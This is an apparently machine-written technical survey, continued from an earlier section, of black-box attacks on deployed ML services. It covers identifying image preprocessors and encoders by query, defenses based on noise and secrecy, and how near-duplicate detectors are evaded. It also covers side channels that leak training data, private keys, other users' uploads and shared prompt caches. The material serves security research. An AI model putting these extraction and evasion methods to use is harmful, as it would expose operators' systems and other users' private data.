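Guess and check works only if the server gives identical uploads the same label, applies the same preprocessor to every image, and that preprocessor is on the tester's list. When one of these conditions fails, the search results show a recognizable pattern. A defender can break the conditions on purpose, but this does not remove the model's errors.

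### The same image gets different labels

If the label changes when the tester uploads the same file again, some part of the system is random or has changed. The tester should rule this out first, because one changed label is enough to reject a candidate, and with a random server the tester would eventually reject even the right one.

A good check for noise is to upload one image of the unstable pair ten times. A deterministic server returns ten identical labels. If noise makes two labels about equally likely, all ten agree with a probability of 2/2¹⁰, or 0.2 percent. An ordinary photograph is a poor choice because most noise doesn't change its label, so a noisy server would look deterministic. Labels that agree within a minute but differ a day later suggest that the operator has updated the model.

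If the same image gets different labels on repeated queries, the tester still can't tell which component is random. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense that adds noise to values inside the network and leaves the input unchanged. With this defense, labels can change between queries even though the preprocessing is fixed.

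### Every candidate fails

On a deterministic server the right candidate cannot fail, so if every candidate fails, the right one is probably missing from the list. A likely reason is that libraries implement the same resizing method differently. According to Quiring and colleagues, the neural network library Caffe scales images with OpenCV, PyTorch uses Pillow, and TensorFlow has its own code. "Bilinear resizing to 224" therefore covers at least three candidates.

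Because an unstable pair reacts to tiny changes, the test can reject a candidate for a small difference between two libraries as firmly as for a completely wrong size. The tester could repeat the test with images slightly farther from the decision boundary, where only larger errors change the label. Nearly correct candidates should then pass more often than those that are further off. This follows from the geometry, but Sitawarin and colleagues did not test it.

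An unlisted first step has the same effect. If the server recompresses an upload before resizing it, the compression can turn two pre-images into different pictures, so even the correct resize fails. The tester should try other kinds of operations before adding more sizes.

Identification may also fail because of a fault in the tester's own tools. For example, saving the test images as JPEG files destroys the pixel changes that the search found. Running the whole procedure on a local model with known preprocessing would reveal such a mistake.

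### Several candidates pass

More than one candidate can pass, because candidates may be nested, as when a guessed crop is larger than the true crop, or equivalent, as when a crop and a resize are applied in the opposite order. Sitawarin and colleagues' algorithm stops at the first candidate that passes, so a tester has to continue through the list to find any others.

The tester can distinguish these cases without queries by running the candidates on the same local images. If the outputs are identical at every upload size that matters, either candidate works. If one candidate discards all the information the other discards and more, the tester should keep that one. Otherwise, one candidate probably passed by luck, and a new unstable pair made from different photographs should separate them.

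### The result holds for only some images

A candidate may pass every test on one photograph and then fail on others. To find out why, the tester can vary the content and the size separately. If the candidate fails on some photographs of the same size, the server may crop according to content, for instance by centering on a face. If it fails only when the size changes, the server may use several resolutions. Testing three photographs at three sizes requires nine unstable pairs, or about 360 queries before any candidate is tested.

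Commercial systems switch between resolutions. Hu and colleagues describe a "detail" setting in OpenAI's interface that adds crops of the image when set to "high" and lets the system choose when set to "auto". They plotted padded grid sweeps of GPT-4o at both settings, but the significance tests they describe cover only the "low" setting.

### When to report "not identifiable"

Hu and colleagues name three situations in which there is no single resolution to identify: cropping that depends on content, routing among several scales, and random resizing. In these cases, they write, the correct output is "non-identifiable under our threat model" rather than a forced estimate.

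The same answer is right when two candidates pass every test the budget allows but produce different processed images at sizes the tester plans to attack. If the remaining candidates all produce the same processed images at those sizes, the tester can report the whole group. In both cases, the report should list the candidates, upload sizes and number of trials so that someone else can continue the search.

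Failure to identify the preprocessor is no evidence that the system is secure. An unaware attack needs no identification at all.

### How noise destroys an unstable pair

Suppose a server adds random noise, and an image gets its usual label 60 percent of the time and one other label the rest of the time. The tester can upload it an odd number of times, n, and take the majority. The majority is right with probability

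Σ C(n, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k above n/2.

Five uploads give a 68 percent chance of getting an answer right, and eleven give 75 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes 67 uploads, and 99 percent takes 133. At 133 uploads per answer, searching the typical resize list takes about 6,500 queries instead of about 49. Even then, if each of the 40 answers needed for the unstable pair has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about a third.

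The 60 percent in this example is higher than a tester should expect. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 per pixel value, about five brightness steps, and the boundary is nearly flat. An image at distance d from the boundary then keeps its label with probability Φ(d/0.02), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability reaches 60 percent at a distance of 0.005. The images of an unstable pair differ by 1/255 in one pixel value. If the boundary runs midway between them, each is at most 0.002 away from it and keeps its label at most 54 percent of the time.

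In a 224 by 224 color image, changing one value typically moves the image only about 1/388 as far in the direction that crosses the boundary. This lowers the probability to about 50.01 percent, so the tester would need more than 100 million uploads to get a reliable majority. The tester would instead have to use images much farther apart and compare how often each label appears, as the grid method compares accuracies.

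### Measured effects of random noise

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) measured how well added noise protects a model. They attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with up to 10,000 queries per image and counted the attacks that failed. The attacker could see the model's scores, tune the step size and average repeated answers. The table also includes adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples.

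| | No defense | Noise of 0.02 | Adversarial training | Training and noise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 74.9% | 73.0% | 61.6% | 58.2% |
| NES attacks that fail | 0% | 24.5% | 72.4% | 86.4% |
| Bandit attacks that fail | 2% | 53.6% | 41.6% | 81.0% |
| Square attacks that fail | 0% | 10.1% | 15.9% | 38.6% |
| SimBA attacks that fail | 28.1% | 61.2% | 65.1% | 95.3% |

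Noise lowers this model's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and how much it helps depends on the attack. The Square Attack still succeeds on about 90 percent of images, and when it succeeds it needs 82 queries on average, compared with 77 without noise.

The theory of Qin and colleagues explains part of the variation. Protection depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's test changes, so an attacker can respond with larger changes. When both had size 0.01, NES almost never failed on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues therefore say that earlier work overestimated the protection from small noise. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021), for example, claimed that such noise can neutralize most query-based attacks. But larger test changes also give the attacker less accurate directions. On ImageNet, raising the change size from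 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1 to 22.8 percent.

Averaging repeated answers helps only some attacks. In a separate ImageNet test, averaging ten answers cut the Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3 to 17.1 percent within the same 10,000 queries. The failure rate of NES rose slightly, from 76.2 to 78.1 percent, because the repeated queries left it fewer rounds. With ten times as many queries, its failure rate fell to 69.1 percent.

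Attacks that receive only labels should lose more strength to noise at their default settings. At a distance of 30 on a 224 by 224 image, noise of 0.02 per value is almost 40,000 times as large as HSJA's test changes. In 2023, Sitawarin and colleagues wrote that small random noise impeded all current decision-based attacks. They also found that larger steps restored most of HSJA's strength against quantization, which is a reason to retune an attack before attributing its failure to the noise.

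Nguyen and colleagues analyze label-only attacks that check whether a new direction reaches the decision boundary sooner than the best one so far. Noise inside the network can reverse the result of this check, and is more likely to do so where the output is sensitive to the noisy layer. On a VGG19 network, the output's sensitivity to that layer grew relative to its sensitivity to the input as images moved toward a wrong label, so the protection should strengthen during the attack. *RobustBlack* (2024), summarizing earlier research, also reports that noise in hidden features protects better than noise in the input.

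Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the altered image fools the model in most runs. That standard understates the risk to a content filter. If an altered image gets past the filter 30 percent of the time, five uploads give it an 83 percent chance of getting through at least once.

### The limits of random preprocessing

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested random preprocessing against attackers with full access to the model. Their attacks on five published defenses succeeded on 96.1 to 100 percent of images without averaging over many random runs at every step, which many researchers had assumed was necessary. Instead, the attacks used smaller steps or more of them.

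Stronger randomness also lowers accuracy, so the operator retrains the model to compensate. If retraining makes the model fully invariant to the randomness, the model behaves as if there were no defense. Gao and colleagues prove this for a classifier that outputs the sign of a single number x. The two classes are normal distributions centered on −1 and +1 with standard deviation 1. The defense adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ.

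The table works out their formulas for σ = 1 and an attacker who may shift x by 0.5.

| Classifier | Right without attack | Share of those still right under attack | Right under attack, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, not retrained | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, majority of many runs | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

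Noise improves the usual measure of robustness, shown in the middle column, but the noisy classifier is right less often under attack than the undefended one because it makes more mistakes to begin with. Taking a majority vote restores the accuracy and removes the apparent protection.

The same pattern appeared in real networks. Retraining a model defended by BaRT, which applies several random transformations in a row, raised its accuracy above 90 percent and brought the attack's success rate close to 100 percent.

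These results are compatible with those of Qin and colleagues, whose attackers could only send queries. Gao and colleagues accept that random preprocessing makes attacks harder for someone with few queries and limited knowledge of the transformations. They add that an attacker may still infer the set of transformations and average over it locally, unless the set changes over time. To infer the set, the attacker would have to identify a range of operations instead of one.

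*DRIFT*, a 2025 paper unrelated to the robot patch attack of the same name, tests its defense against attackers who know the defense and have full access to the model. Accuracy fell to nearly zero with JPEG compression or BaRT, while the new defense kept a ResNet-v2 at about 60 percent for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. This figure needs independent confirmation, because defenses that looked strong in their authors' own tests have often failed later.

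*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) address attacks that use scores. If the first method multiplies all scores by the same random positive number, as its name suggests, the highest score stays highest, so the method would do nothing against a tester who sees only labels.

### Detecting near-duplicate queries

A service can also try to detect the search by keeping a record of each account's uploads, comparing each new upload with the earlier ones, and raising an alarm when too many are nearly the same. Qin and colleagues describe two such proposals from 2020, which rely on malicious queries resembling one another more than ordinary queries do.

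A defender should be able to notice an unstable-pair search. After ten halvings, the two images differ in only about 0.1 percent of their values, so more than half of the search's queries are almost identical. But the search is short, so an alarm set to catch attacks that use thousands of queries might not go off within the first 40 queries.

The candidate tests are less obvious, because pre-images for nearest-neighbor resizing can differ in 95 percent of their pixels and a detector that compares the uploads may miss them. If the detector compares the processed images, every test of the right candidate produces an exact duplicate. The grid searches on vision-language models would need another kind of detector, because they use thousands of grids with random colors. Hu and colleagues suggested query controls for this purpose but did not test any.

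Honest users also send near-duplicates, such as burst photographs, video frames, lightly edited pictures and repeat uploads after a failed connection. If one million honest accounts use a service and the detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them, 1,000 people face a block or a review. Keeping the history also raises privacy concerns, and Qin and colleagues warn that storing and searching a long one takes a lot of resources. A service with a million uploads a day would accumulate about 55 terabytes a year if it kept uncompressed 224 by 224 images, but about 12 gigabytes if it kept 32-byte fingerprints.

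Attackers who adapt to these detectors have weakened them considerably.

### Keeping the preprocessor secret

*Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) proposed hiding the preprocessing layer behind obfuscated logic and a key, and called approximating it "close to impossible". This is not true of ordinary resizing, since an attacker can identify a common setting with about 49 queries.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly concludes that attackers can approximate the preprocessing of files because there are few common choices. It proposes encrypting the input with a secret key before the model reads it, using AES, a standard cipher, on 16-byte blocks. There are too many possible keys for an attacker to try them all. AES also never turns two different blocks into the same one, so the pre-image test has no such pairs to find.

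The proposal is meant to stop attacks designed on other models from working against a malware detector. A photograph classifier using it would have to learn from scrambled pixels, which would probably make it much less accurate.

Keeping the preprocessing secret makes attacks harder, but the small changes that fool a ResNet-18 exist whether or not the attacker knows how the server resizes images. An operator who tests only with attacks that ignore preprocessing will therefore overestimate the model's robustness, and the estimate will no longer hold once someone identifies the preprocessor or finds it in the documentation.

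### Safer resizing

Area averaging computes each new pixel from all the original pixels it covers, with equal weight. An attacker therefore can't change any pixel without affecting the scaled image, and no pixel has an outsized influence. Quiring and colleagues describe this as provably effective at preventing image-scaling attacks, which hide one picture inside another, but note that it is slower than the vulnerable methods.

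Area scaling does not prevent identification, because averages still have pre-images. But it makes identification less useful, since knowing that a model used it gave an attacker no advantage in the 2021 tests by Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz.

Area averaging doesn't make the model itself more robust either. HSJA should need a larger distance against it, but only because the image has more pixels. The average change per pixel value would be about 2.4 brightness steps, the same as on the small image.

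A service that can't use area averaging can check uploads for hidden pictures. The changed pixels are evenly spaced, so they produce peaks at predictable places in the image's frequency spectrum. Quiring and colleagues detected 99 to 100 percent of attacks that replaced the whole scaled image. When an attack changed only a small area, frequency methods found 90 percent, and methods that compare pixels found at least three quarters. Attackers who knew about the detector defeated the frequency methods but not the pixel comparisons, so Quiring and colleagues recommend using both.

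Limiting the upload size also makes it harder to hide a picture in an upload. Nearest-neighbor resizing to 224×224 pixels uses about 5 percent of the pixels in a 1024×1024 upload but 77 percent of those in a 256×256 one, so hiding a picture in the smaller upload would require altering most of the visible image. However, the limit also helps attackers who don't know about the preprocessing, because resizing discards fewer of their changes when the upload is small.

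Showing users the processed image protects someone who uploads a file from a stranger, because they can see a hidden picture before the model acts on it. It doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the account, and it exposes the preprocessing, since one preview of a test pattern can reveal the crop and the resizing method. An operator therefore has to choose between showing users the processed image and keeping the preprocessing secret.

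Size limits and previews remain proposals, supported here by reasoning rather than tests. Hu and colleagues suggest other defenses for vision-language models, including random preprocessing and dividing images into patches with convolutional layers. They write that these would protect the hidden settings, but they report no experiment in which the grid search fails against them.

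## What else outsiders can learn about the system around a model

A preprocessor is only one hidden part of a deployed system. A language model service, for example, has settings that control how it picks words, a tokenizer that splits text into units, and often output filters and a cache of recent requests. Outsiders have inferred facts about all of these with much the same reasoning used to identify a preprocessor from class labels.

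### When answers can identify a component

The tester needs a limited set of hypotheses, an input for which they predict different answers, and an output detailed enough to show the difference. For image preprocessing, the hypotheses come from the candidate list, and an unstable pair is so sensitive that even a class label is detailed enough.

No number of queries can distinguish two components that behave identically on every input the service permits. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) defines a model, for a user who can only send queries, as the collection of its response distributions, so two models differ only if at least one query produces different distributions. A limit on the length or format of requests can therefore hide a difference by excluding the inputs that would reveal it.

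The number of queries a tester needs depends on the fraction ρ of possible queries that reveal nothing about the hidden property. If the tester picks m queries at random, the probability that none of them reveals anything is ρᵐ. For ρ = 0.7 and ten queries, that is 2.8 percent.

Helm and colleagues prove a bound of this form for sorting systems into two classes. It also has a term that shrinks only as the tester collects more systems whose class is already known, so extra queries can't make up for missing examples. In one test, they built 120 question-answering systems, some of which could look up restricted finance or personnel files of a fictional company. With 80 labeled systems, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to separate the two groups almost without error. But an outsider rarely has 80 labeled systems similar to a commercial service.

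### Sampling settings from repeated answers

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The service usually removes the unlikely tokens, then draws one of the rest at random. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

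In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023), Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues infer a language model's decoding method and its parameter value from the generated text alone. They send the same prompt many times and count the different first words that come back.

Suppose a prompt asks for a random digit, and the model gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10 percent. A tester sends the prompt 20 times and sees only 2, 3, 5 and 7. There are 210 ways to choose four digits, so without a cut-off the chance of seeing at most four different ones is no more than 210 × 0.4²⁰, or about two in a million. The service almost certainly excludes some digits, but it might still allow a fifth that happened not to appear. If it chose equally among five digits, the chance that one was missing would be about 5 × 0.8²⁰, or 6 percent, after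 20 answers and 0.07 percent after 40.

Four digits would fit top-k sampling with k = 4, but also top-p sampling with p above 0.3 and up to 0.4. A second prompt can distinguish the two, for example one where the most likely word has a probability of 50 percent. Top-p sampling would then keep only that word, while top-k sampling would still keep four.

Real models don't spread their probabilities so evenly, and a large k takes many more samples. Even with equal probabilities, Ippolito and colleagues' formula gives 2k·ln k as the number of answers needed, which is 295 for k = 40 and 921 for k = 100. They ask for random nouns and random adverbs, up to 3,200 times each, and stop early when both counts agree and every word has appeared at least twice.

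They tested it on four open models, with 100 random values of k between 1 and 500 for each. Depending on the model, the estimate was exactly right for 0 to 44 percent of the values and within 5 of the true value for 71 to 81 percent.

Estimating p also requires a good guess at the model's own probabilities. When GPT-2's probabilities were used as the guess, with 3,000 answers to each of two prompts, the estimate came within 0.05 of the true p for 93 percent of systems based on GPT-2 but only 23 percent of those based on GPT-3.

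Ippolito and colleagues also tried the method on ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23. When they asked it to roll a 20-sided die, it returned only 14 of the 20 numbers. Four prompts, with 115 to 500 answers each, gave estimates of p from 0.74 to 0.86, with an average of 0.81. They could not check this value, and the four estimates should have agreed more closely if ChatGPT used a single p and the guessed probabilities were accurate.

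With either k = 1 or a very small p, the service always picks the most likely token. A service that stores its first answer and returns it again looks the same to a tester. If a service sends each request at random to one of four different models, and each always picks its own most likely token, the tester may mistake the mixture for top-k sampling with k = 4.

### The encoder behind an image classifier

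Many companies build an image classifier by training a small classifier on the output of a public encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows how to identify which encoder a service uses. For classifiers, the method requires only hard labels.

The method works like testing a preprocessor with pre-images. For each candidate encoder, the tester starts from random noise and adjusts it until the encoder gives it nearly the same embedding as a chosen photograph. If the service uses that encoder, its classifier receives nearly the same input for both images and should give them the same label. If the service uses a different encoder, the two embeddings have little in common.

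Fu and colleagues made 50 such images per candidate, five for each of ten photographs. Testing six candidates therefore takes about 310 queries to the service, including those for the original photographs. Making the images takes far more queries, 1 million to each candidate encoder. Fu and colleagues estimate that this costs at most about $100 per candidate if the encoder is available only as a paid service.

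They built 18 classification services from six encoders and three image collections. The method identified the right encoder for 16 of them and gave no answer for the other two. They say in their introduction that it never picks a wrong encoder, even when the right one is missing from the list of candidates. But when they removed the right encoder from the list for six of the services, the method picked a wrong one for one of the six.

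The published scores explain the error. The method accepts a candidate if its share of matching labels is more than 1.7 standard deviations above the average for all candidates. In the failed case, one wrong candidate matched on one image out of 50 and the other four matched on none. With five candidates, that single match was enough to put the wrong candidate 1.79 standard deviations above the average, so the method accepted it.

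One of the correct answers is just as fragile. On a service that classifies food, the right encoder matched on one image out of 50 and the others matched on none. That single match gives a score of 2.04, the highest possible with six candidates, so a tester should look at the number of matches as well as the score.

Knowing which encoder a service uses makes the service much easier to copy. Fu and colleagues labeled 50,000 images by querying a service that sorts small pictures into ten categories, then trained copies on the labels. A copy built on the right encoder agreed with the service on 92.8 percent of test images, compared with 69.1 percent for one built on a wrong encoder and 15.8 percent for a network trained from scratch.

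### How a filter can reveal training data

Besides facts about the system, such as its sampling settings and encoder, some components reveal other people's data. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, call such a leak a privacy side channel. By probing a component around the model, an attacker can learn much more about the training data or other users' requests than the model alone would reveal. They found such leaks in training data filters, input processing, output filters and query filters.

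Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. To protect privacy, some services use an output filter that compares each output with an index of that data and blocks any match. If the filter works exactly as described, it also lets outsiders learn that any passage the service outputs is not in the index.

Showing that a passage is in the index is harder. If the service doesn't write the passage, either the filter blocked it or the model wouldn't have written it anyway. Debenedetti and colleagues separate the two explanations with a prompt that repeats the passage several times and stops just before the end of the last copy. A capable model will almost always complete it, so if the service doesn't produce the ending, the filter probably blocked it. Where a service lets users switch the filter off, as some do, the tester can compare the answers with and without it.

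GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, has a filter of this kind that users can switch on and off. Debenedetti and colleagues used it to estimate when Copilot's training data ended. They sampled changes from tqdm, a popular software project whose public history records the date of every change, choosing only changes whose code was still in the latest version. They then tested whether Copilot would write each change's code with the filter on.

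Copilot reproduced the code from every sampled change made after October 2021. The filter usually blocked code from earlier changes, although several got through. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that GitHub had last collected training data in about October 2021, which is also when the data for other OpenAI models of the time ended. The evidence comes from a single project, and the filter seems to use approximate matching. A few misclassified changes matter little, however, because the date comes from a jump in the proportion of changes that Copilot reproduced.

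Copilot's training data was public code, so the experiment exposed nobody's secrets. To see what could happen with private data, Debenedetti and colleagues ran a simulation with GPT-Neo, a family of open language models. They built a filter from GPT-Neo's training data and added 1,000 private cryptographic keys, which the models had never seen, to its index.

The attack begins with the standard first line of a key file, uses the filter to test which token can come next, adds that token and repeats. Because it finds one token at a time, the numbers of guesses for each token add up instead of multiplying. It recovered about 90 percent of the keys, using 338,000 to 376,000 queries on average, depending on the model's size. Without the filter, no number of queries could have extracted the keys. The danger is limited to filters that cover the whole training set, and Copilot's was the only widely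 deployed one that Debenedetti and colleagues knew of.

### Leaks from deduplication, tokenizers and query filters

Developers usually remove duplicates from training data, partly because models memorize repeated examples more easily. Debenedetti and colleagues show that an attacker who can add data to the training set can exploit this to find out whether a certain photograph is in it. The attacker adds a copy of the photograph with a wrong label. If the developer's filter deletes all copies of any duplicated image, it removes the planted copy only when the original is also in the set. After training, the attacker checks how confident the model is in the wrong label. Low confidence suggests that the filter removed the copy, and therefore that the original was in the set.

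On a standard collection of small images, this attack detected 98 percent of the photographs that were present and raised false alarms for only 0.01 percent of those that weren't. The best attack in the comparison without deduplication detected 6.3 percent. The paper still recommends removing duplicates, because leaving them in is the greater privacy risk.

Deduplication can also undermine differential privacy, a training method with a mathematical guarantee. Roughly, one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a parameter of the guarantee. For ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. When Debenedetti and colleagues removed duplicates before training with ε = 1, they measured an actual ε of at least 7.5 for the whole system, which allows a factor of about 1,800. The guarantee still holds for the data that reaches the training algorithm, but it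 doesn't cover deduplication, where one photograph can determine whether hundreds of others stay in the set.

An outsider can learn about a model's tokenizer by using the limit on how much text the model can process. Suppose the limit is N tokens. The tester writes "My favorite color is red", then repeats some string 3N/4 times, then writes "My favorite color is". If the string is a single token, everything fits and the model answers "red". If it is two tokens, the repeated text takes up 1.5N tokens and pushes the first sentence out of the model's input. Recovering GPT-2's entire vocabulary this way took about 820 million queries, and the result included the usernames of individual Reddit users. Finding out how the tokenizer splits one particular text takes far fewer queries, roughly 30,000 per megabyte.

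Query filters can reveal what other customers upload. To defend against decision-based attacks, a service may look for near-duplicates among the uploads of all its accounts, so that attackers can't avoid detection by spreading their queries over several accounts. If an attacker uploads a picture and the service rejects it, someone has probably uploaded nearly the same picture. In a simulation with 1,000 pictures that users had uploaded and 1,000 that they hadn't, this test was correct for every picture. Keeping a separate history for each account would prevent this leak, but it would let an attacker avoid detection by opening more accounts.

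### Which model is answering

Many customers reach language models through a gateway, which offers models from different companies through one interface. They can't see whether the gateway uses the advertised model or a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a dishonest provider could mix answers from both models at random or use the real model only for queries that look like tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a market study in which about 45.8 percent of the endpoints tested at unofficial resellers failed an identity check.

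Zhang and colleagues' own method, IRIS, prompts a model for random numbers or strings. Language models' answers to such prompts aren't truly random, and each model has its own biases, such as using some digits too often or avoiding repeats. The tester first collects answers from the advertised model and possible substitutes, then trains a classifier on 179 features of the text. Among 17 models available through the gateway OpenRouter, the classifier identified the correct one 68 percent of the time from one answer and 98 percent of the time from 32.

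A gateway that replaces only some answers is harder to detect. Suppose it sends 10 percent of requests to a substitute, and half of the substitute's answers are ones the advertised model would almost never give. Each query then has a 5 percent chance of exposing the gateway, and the chance of finding nothing in 60 queries is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. Halving the share of replaced answers roughly doubles the number of queries needed. If the advertised model also gives such answers fairly often, the tester has to detect a small shift in their frequency, and halving the share quadruples the number needed.

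To measure this, Zhang and colleagues mixed real answers from pairs of the 17 models. When 30 percent of the answers came from the substitute, a test using 80 queries detected the substitution 85 percent of the time and falsely flagged 1.7 percent of honest endpoints. The 85 percent figure covers only the 218 of 272 pairs that were distinct enough to test. The other 54 include many closely related models, so a gateway that substitutes a smaller model from the same family would be harder to detect.

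IRIS also did much better than an older test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). A comparison on six sizes of the model Qwen3 used sets of answers in which a fifth came from a substitute. With 32 queries, IRIS ranked such a set as more suspicious than an honest one 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the older test and 50 percent for guessing. However, the comparison used prompts for random strings, while the older test is designed for ordinary questions, which a dishonest provider would find harder to recognize as an audit.

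### Numerical precision and hardware

Two providers can run the same model and give different answers. Many providers store the weights at lower precision to save memory, which is another form of quantization, and providers use different low-level programs for the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues requested one openly available model from several OpenRouter providers, and IRIS could tell the providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs.

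They attribute the differences to precision and to the low-level programs, but the comparison shows only that the answers differ. A tester would need reference answers from the same model at each likely precision to identify the precision a provider uses.

The evidence on hardware is even weaker. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, repeatedly sent the same text to an OpenAI model that returns embeddings. The values in unusually fast responses differed from those in most other responses by about 0.00001 to 0.0001. Some especially slow responses differed from both groups. Gu and colleagues suggest that the service stores some intermediate results at lower precision and that different graphics processors handled some of the requests, but they did not test either explanation. Most differences this small would not show up in ordinary text, because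 they rarely change which word the model picks.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) proposes trusted execution environments as a remedy. These are protected areas of a processor that can prove to an outsider which program they are running. Outsiders would then have direct evidence instead of having to infer what is running from the answers, but only if providers adopt these environments.

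### Response times and shared caches

To save work, many services cache the intermediate results for a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the first word of the answer arrives sooner. If all customers share the cache, a fast response can reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. In the full version of their test, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account sent a prompt that shared the first 95 percent. Because the letters were random, nobody else could plausibly have sent the same text. They repeated this 250 times, timed 250 fresh prompts for comparison, and counted a difference in timing as real only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

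A test takes 750 requests if the first account sends each prompt once. At two providers, that account had to send each prompt 25 times, probably because several servers kept separate caches, so the test took 6,750 requests. Even the larger test cost less than $10 on the chat models.

Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. For the chat models of OpenAI and Anthropic, they found sharing only within an organization, as both companies' documentation described. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the results to them.

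The timing test can also miss a cache. DeepSeek reports how many tokens in each prompt came from its cache, so Gu and colleagues knew their prompts had reached it, but they found no difference in response times. They had the right hypotheses and input, but the response times were too coarse to reveal the cache.

Caching also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model, if it is a transformer, must be decoder-only, which OpenAI had not made public. The model responded faster to texts with the same beginning and different endings. The embeddings changed with the ending, so the service wasn't returning a stored answer but reusing stored results for the beginning. This works in a decoder-only network, where each token's results depend only on earlier tokens, but not in an encoder, where a new ending changes the results for every token.

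Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct another user's prompt word by word. They could not reliably detect a single additional cached token, and they could not simply repeat a measurement, because each attempt caches the attacker's own prompt.

A gateway could bring back the problem that providers fixed. If it sends all its customers' requests through one account, a provider that separates its caches by account would still treat those customers as one customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) investigates whether this happens at OpenRouter.

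### Labels, text, probabilities or timing

The table lists what a tester has to observe in each case and whether anyone has tried the method on a live service. The query counts are for the service under test and exclude any preparation.

| What the tester learns | Output needed | Queries | Live test and confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | Labels | About 310 for six candidates | None, the researchers built the services |
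| Another user's upload | Accepted or rejected | 1 per picture | None, simulated |
| Top-k setting | Text | Up to 6,400 | None, the researchers set k |
| Top-p setting | Text | 6,000, or 940 on ChatGPT | ChatGPT, unconfirmed |
| End of training data | Text | Not reported | Copilot, same date as related models |
| Served model | Text | 32 for 98 percent accuracy | OpenRouter, compared with its own model names |
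| Photograph in the training set | Probabilities | 1 per planted copy | None, simulated |
| Shared cache | Timing | 750 to 6,750 | 17 providers, documentation agrees for two |

Finding an encoder from labels takes fewer queries than finding a top-k setting from text, even though labels are a coarse output, because the tester can prepare images for each candidate encoder in advance. To find the top-k setting, the tester has to wait for rare words to turn up by chance.

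An operator who returns only labels or text would therefore remove at most one of these leaks, the one that relies on the model's confidence. Delaying cached answers until they take as long as fresh ones would hide the cache. According to Gu and colleagues, the provider would still save computing time, but its customers would lose the faster responses.
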